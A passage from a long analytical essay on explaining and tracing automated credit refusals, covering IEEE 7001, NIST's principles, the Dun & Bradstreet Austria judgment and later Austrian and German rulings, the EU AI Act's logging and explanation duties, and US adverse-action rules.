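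Persuasion is the most dangerous thing to mistake for understanding, because a persuasive explanation produces agreement, which looks like success. Chazette and colleagues note that explanations can lead people to accept incorrect suggestions. The lender could test for this by slipping some faulty refusals into an employee's files and comparing how many the employee overrules with and without explanations. Explanations that help the employee understand should increase that number, while those that only persuade would reduce it.

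### Four hard cases

Suppose the lender replaces its model with a list of 400 rules, and software applies the first one that fits. Each rule is clear, for instance "refuse if monthly income is under 1,500 euros and debts exceed 5,000 euros". In Lipton's terms, the list is decomposable but barely simulatable, and he warned that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

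An applicant refused under rule 212 can understand which rule led to the refusal. She can't easily tell what would have got her the loan, because with a higher income she would get past rule 212 but might fall under rule 305. An auditor who asks whether the list disadvantages self-employed people has to work out how all 400 rules interact. The list as a whole is therefore hard for anyone to understand without further tools. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) report in *IEEE P7001* that the engineers who drafted a transparency standard faced a similar question about whether something is transparent if people can inspect every part but can't understand the behaviour that emerges.

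A broker who has sent the lender thousands of clients may predict its decisions very well without knowing why it makes them. Speith and colleagues count this as a form of understanding, since prediction can rest on observed patterns alone. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), however, argues that leaving the black box "entirely untouched" seems to defeat the purpose of the field. The disagreement largely disappears once we specify what the understanding is for. The broker understands the lender well enough to advise clients where to apply, but not well enough to help one of them contest a refusal. The broker's predictions may also fail when the lender changes its model, and the broker wouldn't know why.

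A person can understand an explanation and still misunderstand the decision if the explanation is clear but false. Suppose a system refuses a loan because the applicant's income is 1,400 euros, but the letter gives her short time at her address as the reason. She could repeat that reason to a tester, but she would wrongly expect approval if she had lived there for ten years. Rerunning the system with that change would still produce a refusal. Tests of understanding should therefore compare people's answers with what the system does, not with the explanation.

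Bohlender and Köhl wouldn't call such a letter an explanation, because it carries no information about the real cause. By contrast, a letter that gives an income of 1,400 euros as the reason is faithful to what the system did, and it lets the applicant see that the lender had the wrong figure.

However, requiring an explanation to be strictly true is too demanding. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are true enough to improve understanding. For example, "Your income was too low for this loan" leaves out every other input to the score. This omission is harmless unless one of those inputs would lead to a refusal even at a higher income. The applicant would then wait for a pay rise, apply again and be refused again.

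In the last case, the applicant understands the refusal but can't change it, and a better explanation wouldn't help her do so. The lender refuses anyone who went bankrupt within the past five years, and she went bankrupt three years ago. She can predict a refusal if she reapplies tomorrow, check that the date is right, and work out that she has two years to wait. She understands the refusal well enough to check it, plan around it and argue against the rule. A test that counted how many refused applicants later got a loan would wrongly classify this explanation as a failure.

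### Published criteria

IEEE, an international association of engineers, has published the most detailed criteria for each category of stakeholder in its standard IEEE 7001-2021. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each category, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The standard came out in March 2022 and is free to read, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022).

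As Winfield and colleagues explain, the draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the stakeholder. Its five stakeholder groups are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The levels below are for two of these groups and come from the abbreviated version for robots. Level 0 means no transparency.

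| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A dated log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
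| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators build on one another and mostly concern traceability. Those for users mostly concern understandability, and a designer can choose among them, for instance by offering an interactive guide instead of a written manual. The functions at levels 3 and 4 would support assessing and predicting, but an assessor checks only whether they are present. A robot whose answers to "why" questions nobody could follow might still pass this check, although the definition requires the information to be meaningful. The check does not evaluate whether the information given to users produces adequate understanding, a step that *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes in its list of measures.

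The scheme has no group for people affected by a decision, even though the draft covers loan recommendation systems. If the lender treats a loan applicant as a member of the public, the levels Winfield and colleagues describe for that group mainly entitle her to learn that she is dealing with a machine and what data it collects. If it treats her as a user, she might learn why the system made its recommendation. The draft also counts a system as compliant if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want the level reported for each group.

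In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), the US standards agency NIST's first principle, "explanation", requires a system to give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The second, "meaningful", requires that the intended audience can understand these explanations. "Explanation accuracy" requires that the explanations correctly reflect why the system produced the output or how it works. "Knowledge limits" requires that the system operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

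The most useful distinction in NIST's principles is between the second, that an explanation be meaningful to its recipient, and the third, that it be accurate. The applicant can understand the letter that gives her address as the reason for the decision, but that reason is wrong, whereas a printout of every weight in the model would be accurate but mean nothing to her. NIST also separates the accuracy of an explanation from that of the decision, since a system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong result. But the principles set no minimum standard, so a lender would still have to decide how many applicants must understand an explanation, and how well.

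Neither text covers the person who approves a system, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues do in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). They worry that people who approve frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, may rely on polished safety documents, some of them written by AI, that nobody has properly understood. They propose that the approver write a Personal Understanding Statement, whose main claim is that "my understanding is sufficient" for the decision.

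The statement covers the argument that the system is safe, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why the approver faces this decision rather than another. The approver has to show that they can reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. They must also say whether they understand a point themselves or defer to someone else, and justify any deference.

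The statement also lists what the approver doesn't understand. Each entry records how well they understand the point and whether the decision depends on understanding it. The manager at the lender might write that they don't know how the scoring model combines its inputs, but that for this model, approval depends only on its measured error rate. That gap is acceptable. Approval does depend on how often the agent misreads bank statements, so if the manager doesn't know this, they have to find out, rely on someone they have good reason to trust, or not approve the system.

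But people can't list gaps they haven't noticed, and the overconfidence Rozenblit and Keil found suggests they will miss many. Barrett and colleagues propose tests to expose these gaps, such as having people defend the safety argument without help from AI or respond to a plausible but flawed machine-generated argument. They worked through the method for a fictional robot company and for a book's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and found it workable on paper. They have not yet tried the tests on decision-makers.

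### Criteria for the refused loan

The table below applies the abilities in Speith and colleagues' scheme to the lender. The row for the approving manager is based on Barrett and colleagues. The last column lists evidence a tester could collect.

| Stakeholder | Question | Ability needed | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Should I complain, change something or go elsewhere? | Assessing, intervening | She spots a wrong figure in a refusal and names a change that alters the outcome in a rerun, or correctly says that none would |
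| Employee | Should I overrule this refusal? | Assessing | The employee overrules faulty refusals and confirms sound ones at normal working speed |
| Developer | Why does this error occur, and how can I stop it? | Explaining, intervening | The fix also works on cases the developer hasn't seen |
| Auditor | Is the system fair overall, and will it stay fair? | Assessing, predicting | The auditor correctly forecasts refusal rates for new groups of applicants |
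| Investigator | What caused this refusal? | Explaining | The account holds up when someone reruns the decision without the supposed cause |
| Approving manager | Is the system good enough to use here? | Predicting, challenging | The manager finds a planted flaw in the safety argument without help from AI |

The requirement in the employee's row is currently hard to meet at the lender, because half a minute per file leaves little time to assess anything. The applicant's row raises a conflict of interest between the lender and the applicant. Speith and colleagues warn that an organisation with such a conflict may have an incentive to give people misleading explanations and a false sense of understanding. If the lender also chose the test, it could ask applicants just to repeat the letter, so someone else, perhaps the regulator, should choose it.

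## Why neither requirement can replace the other

A company that writes its own explanations can give people a clear account that isn't true. A customer in Austria had reason to suspect this after a phone company refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month. Her case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, reached the EU's highest court, whose judgment of 27 February 2025 contains a good argument for requiring decisions to be both traceable and understandable.

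The phone company turned down the customer, called CK in the judgment, because a credit agency's automated assessment had found her creditworthiness insufficient. But the agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, gave CK information, including a score, that showed very good credit standing. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which didn't explain the refusal.

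CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had neither provided this information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The agency still sent CK nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had already received enough information.

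CK took the city to Vienna's administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). Under Austrian law, an enforcement order must state exactly what the company has to do, because the company pays a daily fine until it complies. The judges therefore needed a clear test for compliance, and they asked the EU court what "meaningful" requires.

### The argument from the judgment

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR's requirement to give people "meaningful information" about automated decisions. The Court noted that some language versions emphasise that the information should be useful or relevant, while the English "meaningful" can also mean that people can understand it, and it combined these senses. It also held that people need the information mainly so that they can give their view of the decision and contest it, which they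 cannot do properly without understanding the reasons.

A full trace may still leave a decision hard to understand. If the agency had sent CK its formula, every value it had entered and a description of every step, an expert could have traced the score, but CK might well have understood it no better. In paragraph 59, the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of all the steps is enough, since neither is concise and intelligible.

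The account that CK did receive had the opposite fault. It was easy to understand, saying that the agency had weighted some data equally and found CK creditworthy, but it didn't fit the refusal. In paragraph 58, the Court required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". In paragraph 65, it added that if the real assessment differed from the one described to CK, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the real one. The judges in Vienna thought it highly probable that the account was false, but the Court did not itself make that finding.

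An organisation can therefore meet either requirement and fail the other. The Court didn't put it this way, because it was interpreting a right to information and because Article 15(1)(h) doesn't expressly require a record of each decision. But an agency that hasn't kept the evidence may not know which procedure it applied, let alone be able to prove it.

Meeting both requirements separately isn't enough. The agency could keep a perfect record of the real assessment and send CK a clear letter describing a different assessment. An auditor could trace the decision and CK could understand the letter, but the letter wouldn't be faithful to what the system did. Someone has to write the explanation from the record or check it against the record.

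For a very simple decision, the same account can serve as both the trace and the explanation. If a lender refuses everyone under 18, for example, that rule and the applicant's date of birth are enough for both. The trace and the explanation differ more as decisions become more complex, and the Court held that complexity doesn't release a company from its duty to explain.

### Saying what would have changed the result

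In paragraph 62, the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Software can compute such counterfactual explanations in several ways. For example, the lender whose agent misread an applicant's income could tell her that with 4,100 euros a month instead of 1,400, her estimated risk would have been 7 percent and she would have got the loan.

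The applicant can understand this explanation without knowing anything about the model, and she can see that 1,400 is wrong. If the lender kept the model and the threshold, a regulator can check the claim by rerunning the model with the other figure.

However, the Court wrote only that Vienna's judges "could" find such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible, which leaves the decision to them. A company can also choose which change to mention. If the lender told the applicant only that she would have got the loan with no debts, this might be true, but she wouldn't learn about the misread income. She also couldn't learn from any counterfactual why the lender set its threshold at 10 percent.

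### The expert's list

Before asking the EU court for a ruling, the judges in Vienna had appointed a university professor to determine what the agency should disclose. The professor listed four items as a minimum and added other people's scores so that someone could check whether the four items were accurate.

| Information | What it could show | Who could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | Whether the data were correct, and whether sex counted at all | CK |
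| The formula | Whether the stated method gives the score that the agency calculated | An expert, the court or the data protection authority |
| The value that CK received for each factor | Which factors helped or harmed her | CK, if she also knew the best and worst possible values |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | How far she was from a better or worse value | CK and her lawyer |
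| Other people's scores from the six months before and after hers | Whether the agency really used this formula | An expert, the court or the data protection authority |

The ranges come close to the counterfactual that the Court later suggested. The expert wanted the agency to state where the next range begins on either side, so CK could have seen what change in her data would alter a factor. She or someone else would still have had to use the formula to learn whether that change would also have altered the result.

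A formula that gives the right score for one person is weak evidence that the agency used that formula. In an invented example where 1 is the best value and 5 the worst, CK receives a 1 for age, a 2 for address, a 5 for payment history and an overall score of 4. Equal weighting would give 2.67, so the agency can't have used it. But the score is exactly 4 if age counts for a quarter and payment history for three quarters, and also if address counts for a third and payment history for two thirds, so the agency could pick whichever formula looked better afterwards.

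Other people's scores make this much harder. For someone with a 3 for age, a 1 for address and a 5 for payment history, the formula that uses age gives 4.5 and the one that uses address gives 3.67. That person's real score would rule out at least one of them. The expert wanted at least 100 such scores, with full workings either for all of them or for at least 25 chosen by the court. The agency would have to explain every score that didn't fit. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the agency's computer systems.

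Much of this list is therefore more useful to someone checking an explanation than to the person receiving it. This difference is easy to miss in the case because the expert wanted to make the calculation *nachvollziehbar*, a German word that can mean either "retraceable" or "understandable". A calculation can be *nachvollziehbar* for a professor with 100 comparison cases even if CK cannot understand it.

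In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court summarised the duty as describing which personal data the company used and how. Paragraph 61 of the judgment mentions only which data were used. The press release isn't binding, but its wording fits the judgment's purpose better, because CK could hardly contest a decision with only a list of her own data.

### Who checks an account that contains secrets

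Dun & Bradstreet refused to reveal more because it regarded its method as a trade secret. The expert's comparison cases also contained other people's personal data. The Court held that in both situations the company must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision was incompatible with this requirement because it generally denied access whenever access would endanger a trade secret.

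The Vienna court had also asked whether an authority or court could use the protected material to check that the company's account was true. The Court's answer covers the weighing of interests but doesn't explicitly describe such a check. The authority could carry one out, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs and binds its staff to secrecy, but CK would depend on it to do so. If the authority read the formula only to decide whether it was secret, nobody would have compared the formula with her score.

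### Objections to requiring an explanation

Some philosophers doubt that machines should have to meet this standard, because human decisions are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands for transparent algorithms can amount to a double standard. Kroll notes that we don't understand how people make decisions, and often accept a general description or a justification from them instead.

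This is a good objection to demanding an account of every calculation inside a model. But the Court asked for the procedure and principles behind a result, and we can reasonably ask a loan officer which documents they used and which rule they followed. A lender can also check the reasons given for a machine's decision more strictly than those given for a person's, because it can rerun a fixed scoring model with a different income but can't restore a loan officer's state of mind from last January. If there is a double standard, the lender could also remove it by expecting more of the employee who confirms refusals in half a minute.

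The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine, where doctors use some treatments without knowing why they work. A patient may well prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one that the doctor can explain. But accuracy is measured over many decisions. A model that is right 98 times in 100 may still have used the wrong income for one applicant, who needs to know that to contest her refusal.

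Accuracy is also harder to prove in lending, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model may also be accurate for a bad reason. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Clothes might correlate strongly with income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll thinks reviewers should reject such a model. London's argument therefore works best where people can verify the outcomes and mainly want a correct answer. Even there, someone must be able to show that the version in use is the one that passed the tests.

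Kroll objects that inscrutability is usually a failure of design and governance, so a right to individual explanations addresses the wrong problem. An advertising company may be unable to tell why it showed one person a particular advertisement, but only because it built its system that way. Kroll would rather make organisations disclose their assumptions, choices and reasons for thinking a system adequate. Explanations of single decisions can be plausible stories that make a bad system seem credible, and they don't show whether it treats whole groups unfairly.

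Much of this argument is right, and CK's case supports it. The agency cited secrecy rather than an inability to calculate. In April 2025, SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, announced that it would replace a system with more than 250 possible factors with one that has twelve. It would also publish the points for each factor so that people could work out their own scores. This suggests that much of the earlier opacity was a choice. But good documentation of the whole system wouldn't have told CK that the assessment the phone company received differed from the one she was shown, because finding that out required someone to look at her case.

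A more practical objection is that layered disclosure removes the conflict, because the applicant gets a short explanation and the auditor gets the full record. This is probably the best arrangement, and the Court's procedure for trade secrets is a version of it. It solves the problems of length and secrecy but creates two accounts that can disagree. The Vienna court asked what CK should receive if the information for the authority differed from the information for her. Layered disclosure helps only if someone checks that the short explanation follows from the full record.

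### Rulings since the judgment

Austria's data protection authority reacted within two weeks with a circular to credit agencies (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The authority told them that a general description of their scoring would probably not be enough, that explanations must address the individual case, and that it could fine agencies that failed to comply.

In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a complaint from 2018. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's earlier order in that case, *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), records what the agency had disclosed. The man's rating was 2.02, income, payment behaviour and line of business counted most, and young people were treated as a higher risk. This is fairly easy to understand, but nobody could use it to work out why the rating was 2.02. The agency called the rest a trade secret. According to PPC Land's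 trade-press report *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency never submitted the alleged secrets for review despite repeated requests, and the court gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

A German regional court gave more exact instructions in April 2025 (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). A woman had applied to several banks for loans of around 3,000 euros, and all of them refused. The court ordered the credit agency to state, for each item of her data, what her score would have been without it. If several similar items made no difference one at a time, the agency had to leave them out together. Otherwise, if two unpaid bills were each enough to ruin her score, removing either one would change nothing, and both would wrongly seem harmless.

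The order covers scores the agency sent out between December 2022 and October 2023. To comply, the agency needs the data and model versions it used then, so the woman can get her explanation only if the agency can still trace the scores. The method is also limited, because leaving out her income wouldn't show how a higher income would have affected her score.

In November 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden dealt with the case of a man with no record of payment problems whom a bank had refused a 5,000-euro loan. His SCHUFA score was 85.96 percent, which probably sounds good to most people, but the bank classed it as "significantly increased to high risk". According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA must rank the factors by influence, explain how changes in the data would alter the score, and say why 85.96 percent counted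 as a high risk. The man can probably understand such an explanation, but he can't fully check it because SCHUFA may keep its formula and comparison groups secret. Checking it remains the authority's task.

The right has also proved narrower than these rulings might suggest. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, considered the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had thought it sufficient that the score could have affected him, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof required a finding that a particular automated decision had done so. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court also held that day that the general economic statistics used in a score are not personal data. It left open whether an agency must disclose them when it explains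 its logic.

Requiring people to point to a particular decision makes sense, since there is otherwise nothing to contest. But it can be hard for them to prove that a score led to a refusal, because the company that refused usually holds the evidence. The court in Bayreuth eased this problem. The woman had to show that a bank had turned her down, but the judges then presumed that the score had been decisive, because banks pay for it, and left the agency to prove otherwise.

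The applicant in the lender's case might also fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which cover decisions based "solely" on automated processing, because an employee confirmed her refusal. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the rules might still cover her refusal, since the employee looked at the file for only half a minute, but a court would have to decide. If they don't, she might have to rely on the separate right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

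## What the EU AI Act and US credit law require

If the GDPR doesn't cover the lender's refusal because an employee confirmed it, the AI Act may still entitle the applicant to an explanation. The Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. Annex III lists these uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses the system. A lender that uses a scoring model it trained itself is both provider and deployer.

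The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July, which was six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. The amendments postponed most of those duties, but not the right to an explanation.

### Logs, documentation and instructions

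Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", but the Act doesn't define traceability. It only lists three purposes for the recorded events: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring it in use. Mahale points out that all of these concern the system as a whole. A lender could log enough to notice that refusals had doubled in a month, but not enough to find out which income figure a particular refusal was based on.

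The Act sets minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), these logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no equivalent list for credit decisions.

The documentation rules are much more detailed. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and how the software components feed into one another. The provider must also keep dated and signed test reports. These documents describe the system in general, so they wouldn't show that the lender's agent misread one bank statement. They also may not explain the 10 percent threshold if the lender treats it as a business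 rule separate from the AI system.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks, human oversight and how to collect and read the logs. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical means of explaining an output. These requirements should help the lender's employee, but the Article does not require a test of whether the employee understands the instructions, and it does not entitle the applicant to any information.

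Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. As Mahale notes, the description of the system can therefore be kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did. An auditor who sampled fifty refusals from the past two years might find no logs for most of them. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs under financial services law, which may require a longer period, but lawmakers did not write those rules with the causes of AI decisions in mind.

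Authorities can demand the logs under Article 21, though the provider largely decides what is in them. Mahale also found that the words "agent" and "agentic" don't appear in the Act's rules on high-risk documentation and record-keeping. The July amendments mention agentic AI, but in a list of codes for the bodies that certify systems.

### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current wording of the right. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with an exception for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things:

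- the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure
- the main elements of the decision taken

This wording suits the refused applicant better than the GDPR's rules on "solely" automated decisions, because it still covers her case even though an employee clicked to confirm the result. To explain the system's role, the lender would have to tell her that a model estimated her risk, software compared the estimate with a threshold, and an employee confirmed the result. An honest explanation would probably also include how little time the employee had.

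The "main elements" are harder to define. Mahale reads the phrase narrowly, as covering the substance of the deployer's decision but not how the system produced its output. On that reading, the lender could tell the applicant that her estimated risk was 12 percent and the limit was 10 percent, without telling her that the estimate was based on an income of 1,400 euros.

A broader reading seems better. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but aren't binding, states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The applicant can't contest the refusal effectively if she doesn't know about the wrong figure. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the GDPR. But Article 86 doesn't mention individual factors or data, so a lender could still argue for the narrow reading.

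Even if the lender had bought its model, Article 86 would require the lender, not the supplier that knows how the model works, to give the applicant an explanation. The Act's main list of duties that carry fines leaves out Article 86, so the penalty for ignoring her request depends largely on national law.

### What a refused applicant can use today

| Duty for credit scoring systems | Who owes it | Starts |
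|---|---|---|
| Explain a decision to the person affected (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Investigate serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Documentation, logging and instructions (Articles 11 to 13) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the documentation and logs (Articles 18, 19 and 26) | Provider; deployer for logs | 2 December 2027 |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |

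The European Parliament and the Council of member states explained the delay by saying that the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. They didn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Mahale argues that for sixteen months people have a right to an explanation while the Act obliges nobody to keep the records that could support one. The applicant may not know there is anything to ask about, because the duty to tell her that the lender used a high-risk system was also postponed.

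Her position may be even weaker. Under Article 111(2) as amended, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the high-risk rules begin "only if" those systems undergo significant design changes from that date. Operators include deployers, and Article 111(2) makes an express exception only for the provisions on prohibited practices. Read literally, it removes every scoring system now in use from the scope of Article 86, at least until the system is significantly redesigned after December 2027. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have also been postponed, which gives a lender a second argument against her.

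The applicant's lawyer could answer that a right that began in August 2026 but covered no system would be pointless. Recital 39 also explains the exemption mainly as relief for providers from new requirements and certification. This argument is reasonable, but to accept it a court would have to read the paragraph more narrowly than its wording, and a lender has little reason to concede the point. Mahale, who states that the right is already in force, is therefore correct about the start date but too confident about the right's effect.

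She has better options outside the Act. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers an ordinary loan of 8,000 euros. If a lender uses automated processing to assess her creditworthiness, she can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing, and for a review of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the directive may largely displace it for consumer loans. The GDPR also entitles her to a copy of her data, whether or not an employee took part in the decision. Requesting that copy is probably her surest way to find the 1,400 euro figure, provided the lender has kept it.

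### The standards for logging

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. Once they publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and can have it cited in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A standard on quality management was cited on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The two main standards on logging were still unfinished in Europe in late 2026.

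The first of them, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard on how AI systems should log events. The draft in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), requires organisations to choose which events to log according to risk, and to justify their criteria in the documentation. It requires links between log entries only where the links are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. It recommends timestamps but does not require them.

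Under that draft, a log "can" contain inputs, outputs and decisions. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists narrower compulsory contents, namely error codes, failed operations and recovery steps, along with context such as times and component identifiers. These would help an engineer whose software had crashed, but when an agent misreads 4,100 as 1,400, nothing crashes and there is no error code to log.

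*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached its final draft by June 2026. In November, *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards institute DIN, still listed the German version as a project based on that draft.

The second standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the first and adapts it to the AI Act. The May 2026 draft in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability, which the Act does not. For Article 12, it means the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

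This definition has all four parts that a claim of traceability needs, so it is far more exact than the Act. But it covers only how the system functions, and leaves out the deployer and the person affected. The refusal could count as traceable if the logs showed that the lender had run the approved version on a genuine application, even though nobody could find the misread income.

The draft also requires the provider to decide how much traceability a system needs by examining the hazardous situations it could cause. Harm can be economic, and it includes interference with fundamental rights. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For some systems, this could take well over six months.

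Mahale reports that the consultation on the draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, closed on 20 August 2026. CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, which leaves about six months for the Commission to review it and for providers to adapt. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible, have agreed to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards when the consultation result is positive. They then hold any comments for the next version. If the logging standard takes this route, a critic who asked in August for minimum log contents for credit decisions couldn't get them into the first edition.

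### Who decides what a log contains

Mahale's more basic criticism of this arrangement is that neither the Act nor the Commission's request for the standards states what a log of a credit decision must contain. The Act leaves the content of logs to the standards. The Commission's formal request, a 2025 document known as M/613, covers logging in two sentences, which refer the standards' writers back to the Act by asking for standards that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12".

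One reply is that standards writers can supply what the request omitted, because they know the technology better than legislators do. A fixed list that suited credit scoring would also make little sense for a medical device. Mahale accepted that the standard could narrow the criticism, but assumed that nobody outside the process could read the draft. The published part narrows the criticism by including a definition and a method for setting levels of traceability.

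The draft doesn't remove the problem for the applicant. According to its introduction, the clause on events sets requirements for "how to determine" which events a system logs, so what gets logged will still depend largely on the provider's own risk analysis. A careful provider might conclude that a wrongful refusal is a serious harm and log every figure its agent reads. Another might consider mainly crashes and cyberattacks, and log little that is relevant to a single refusal. Both could probably defend their choice under the draft's definition.

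### Refusal notices in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and since amendments in 1976 it has also required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

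Under Regulation B, a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

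But the notice can be very short. The commentary doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An American in her position might read "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which would accurately describe what the system did. She wouldn't necessarily see the 1,400 dollar figure, though someone who earns 4,100 may well suspect a mistake. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets people get a free copy of a credit report that a lender used against them, but it wouldn't help here because the error arose inside the lender's own system.

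The rule applies whether the lender uses a person, a points table or a neural network. In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the view that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its algorithm is too complex to understand. The bureau added in Circular 2023-03 that ticking the nearest box on its sample form isn't enough if the box doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

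In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. Anyone citing either circular should check whether it was one of them. A withdrawal would affect how the bureau is likely to approach enforcement, but it wouldn't change the duty to give specific and accurate reasons. The circulars only interpreted that duty, which comes from the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary. None of these has an exception for complex models, and applicants can sue under the statute without waiting for the bureau.

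### A duty to give reasons and a duty to keep logs

| | EU AI Act's logging rules | US refusal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk AI systems | Refusals of credit by any method |
| The lender must produce | Logs suited to the system's purpose | Specific principal reasons |
| Who sees the result | Provider, deployer, authorities | Applicant |
| Minimum retention | Six months for logs | 25 months for records of a consumer application |

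A failure to give reasons is easier to notice than a missing log. An applicant who receives no notice, or one that contains only "internal policy", knows straight away and can complain, while a missing log may go undiscovered until an investigator asks for it. A duty to give reasons also affects which model a lender can choose. The lender has to know that it can explain a model's decisions before buying it, even if that model is the most accurate, whereas it could add logs to almost any model without understanding it.

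On the other hand, the applicant can't tell from a notice whether the reasons are true. The commentary's own methods for choosing them show why. A lender that scores applicants with points may compare her points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. In this invented example, she got 10 points for income and 20 for debts:

| Comparison group | Income: average and shortfall | Debts: average and shortfall | Main reason |
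|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just qualified | 25 (15 short) | 30 (10 short) | Income |
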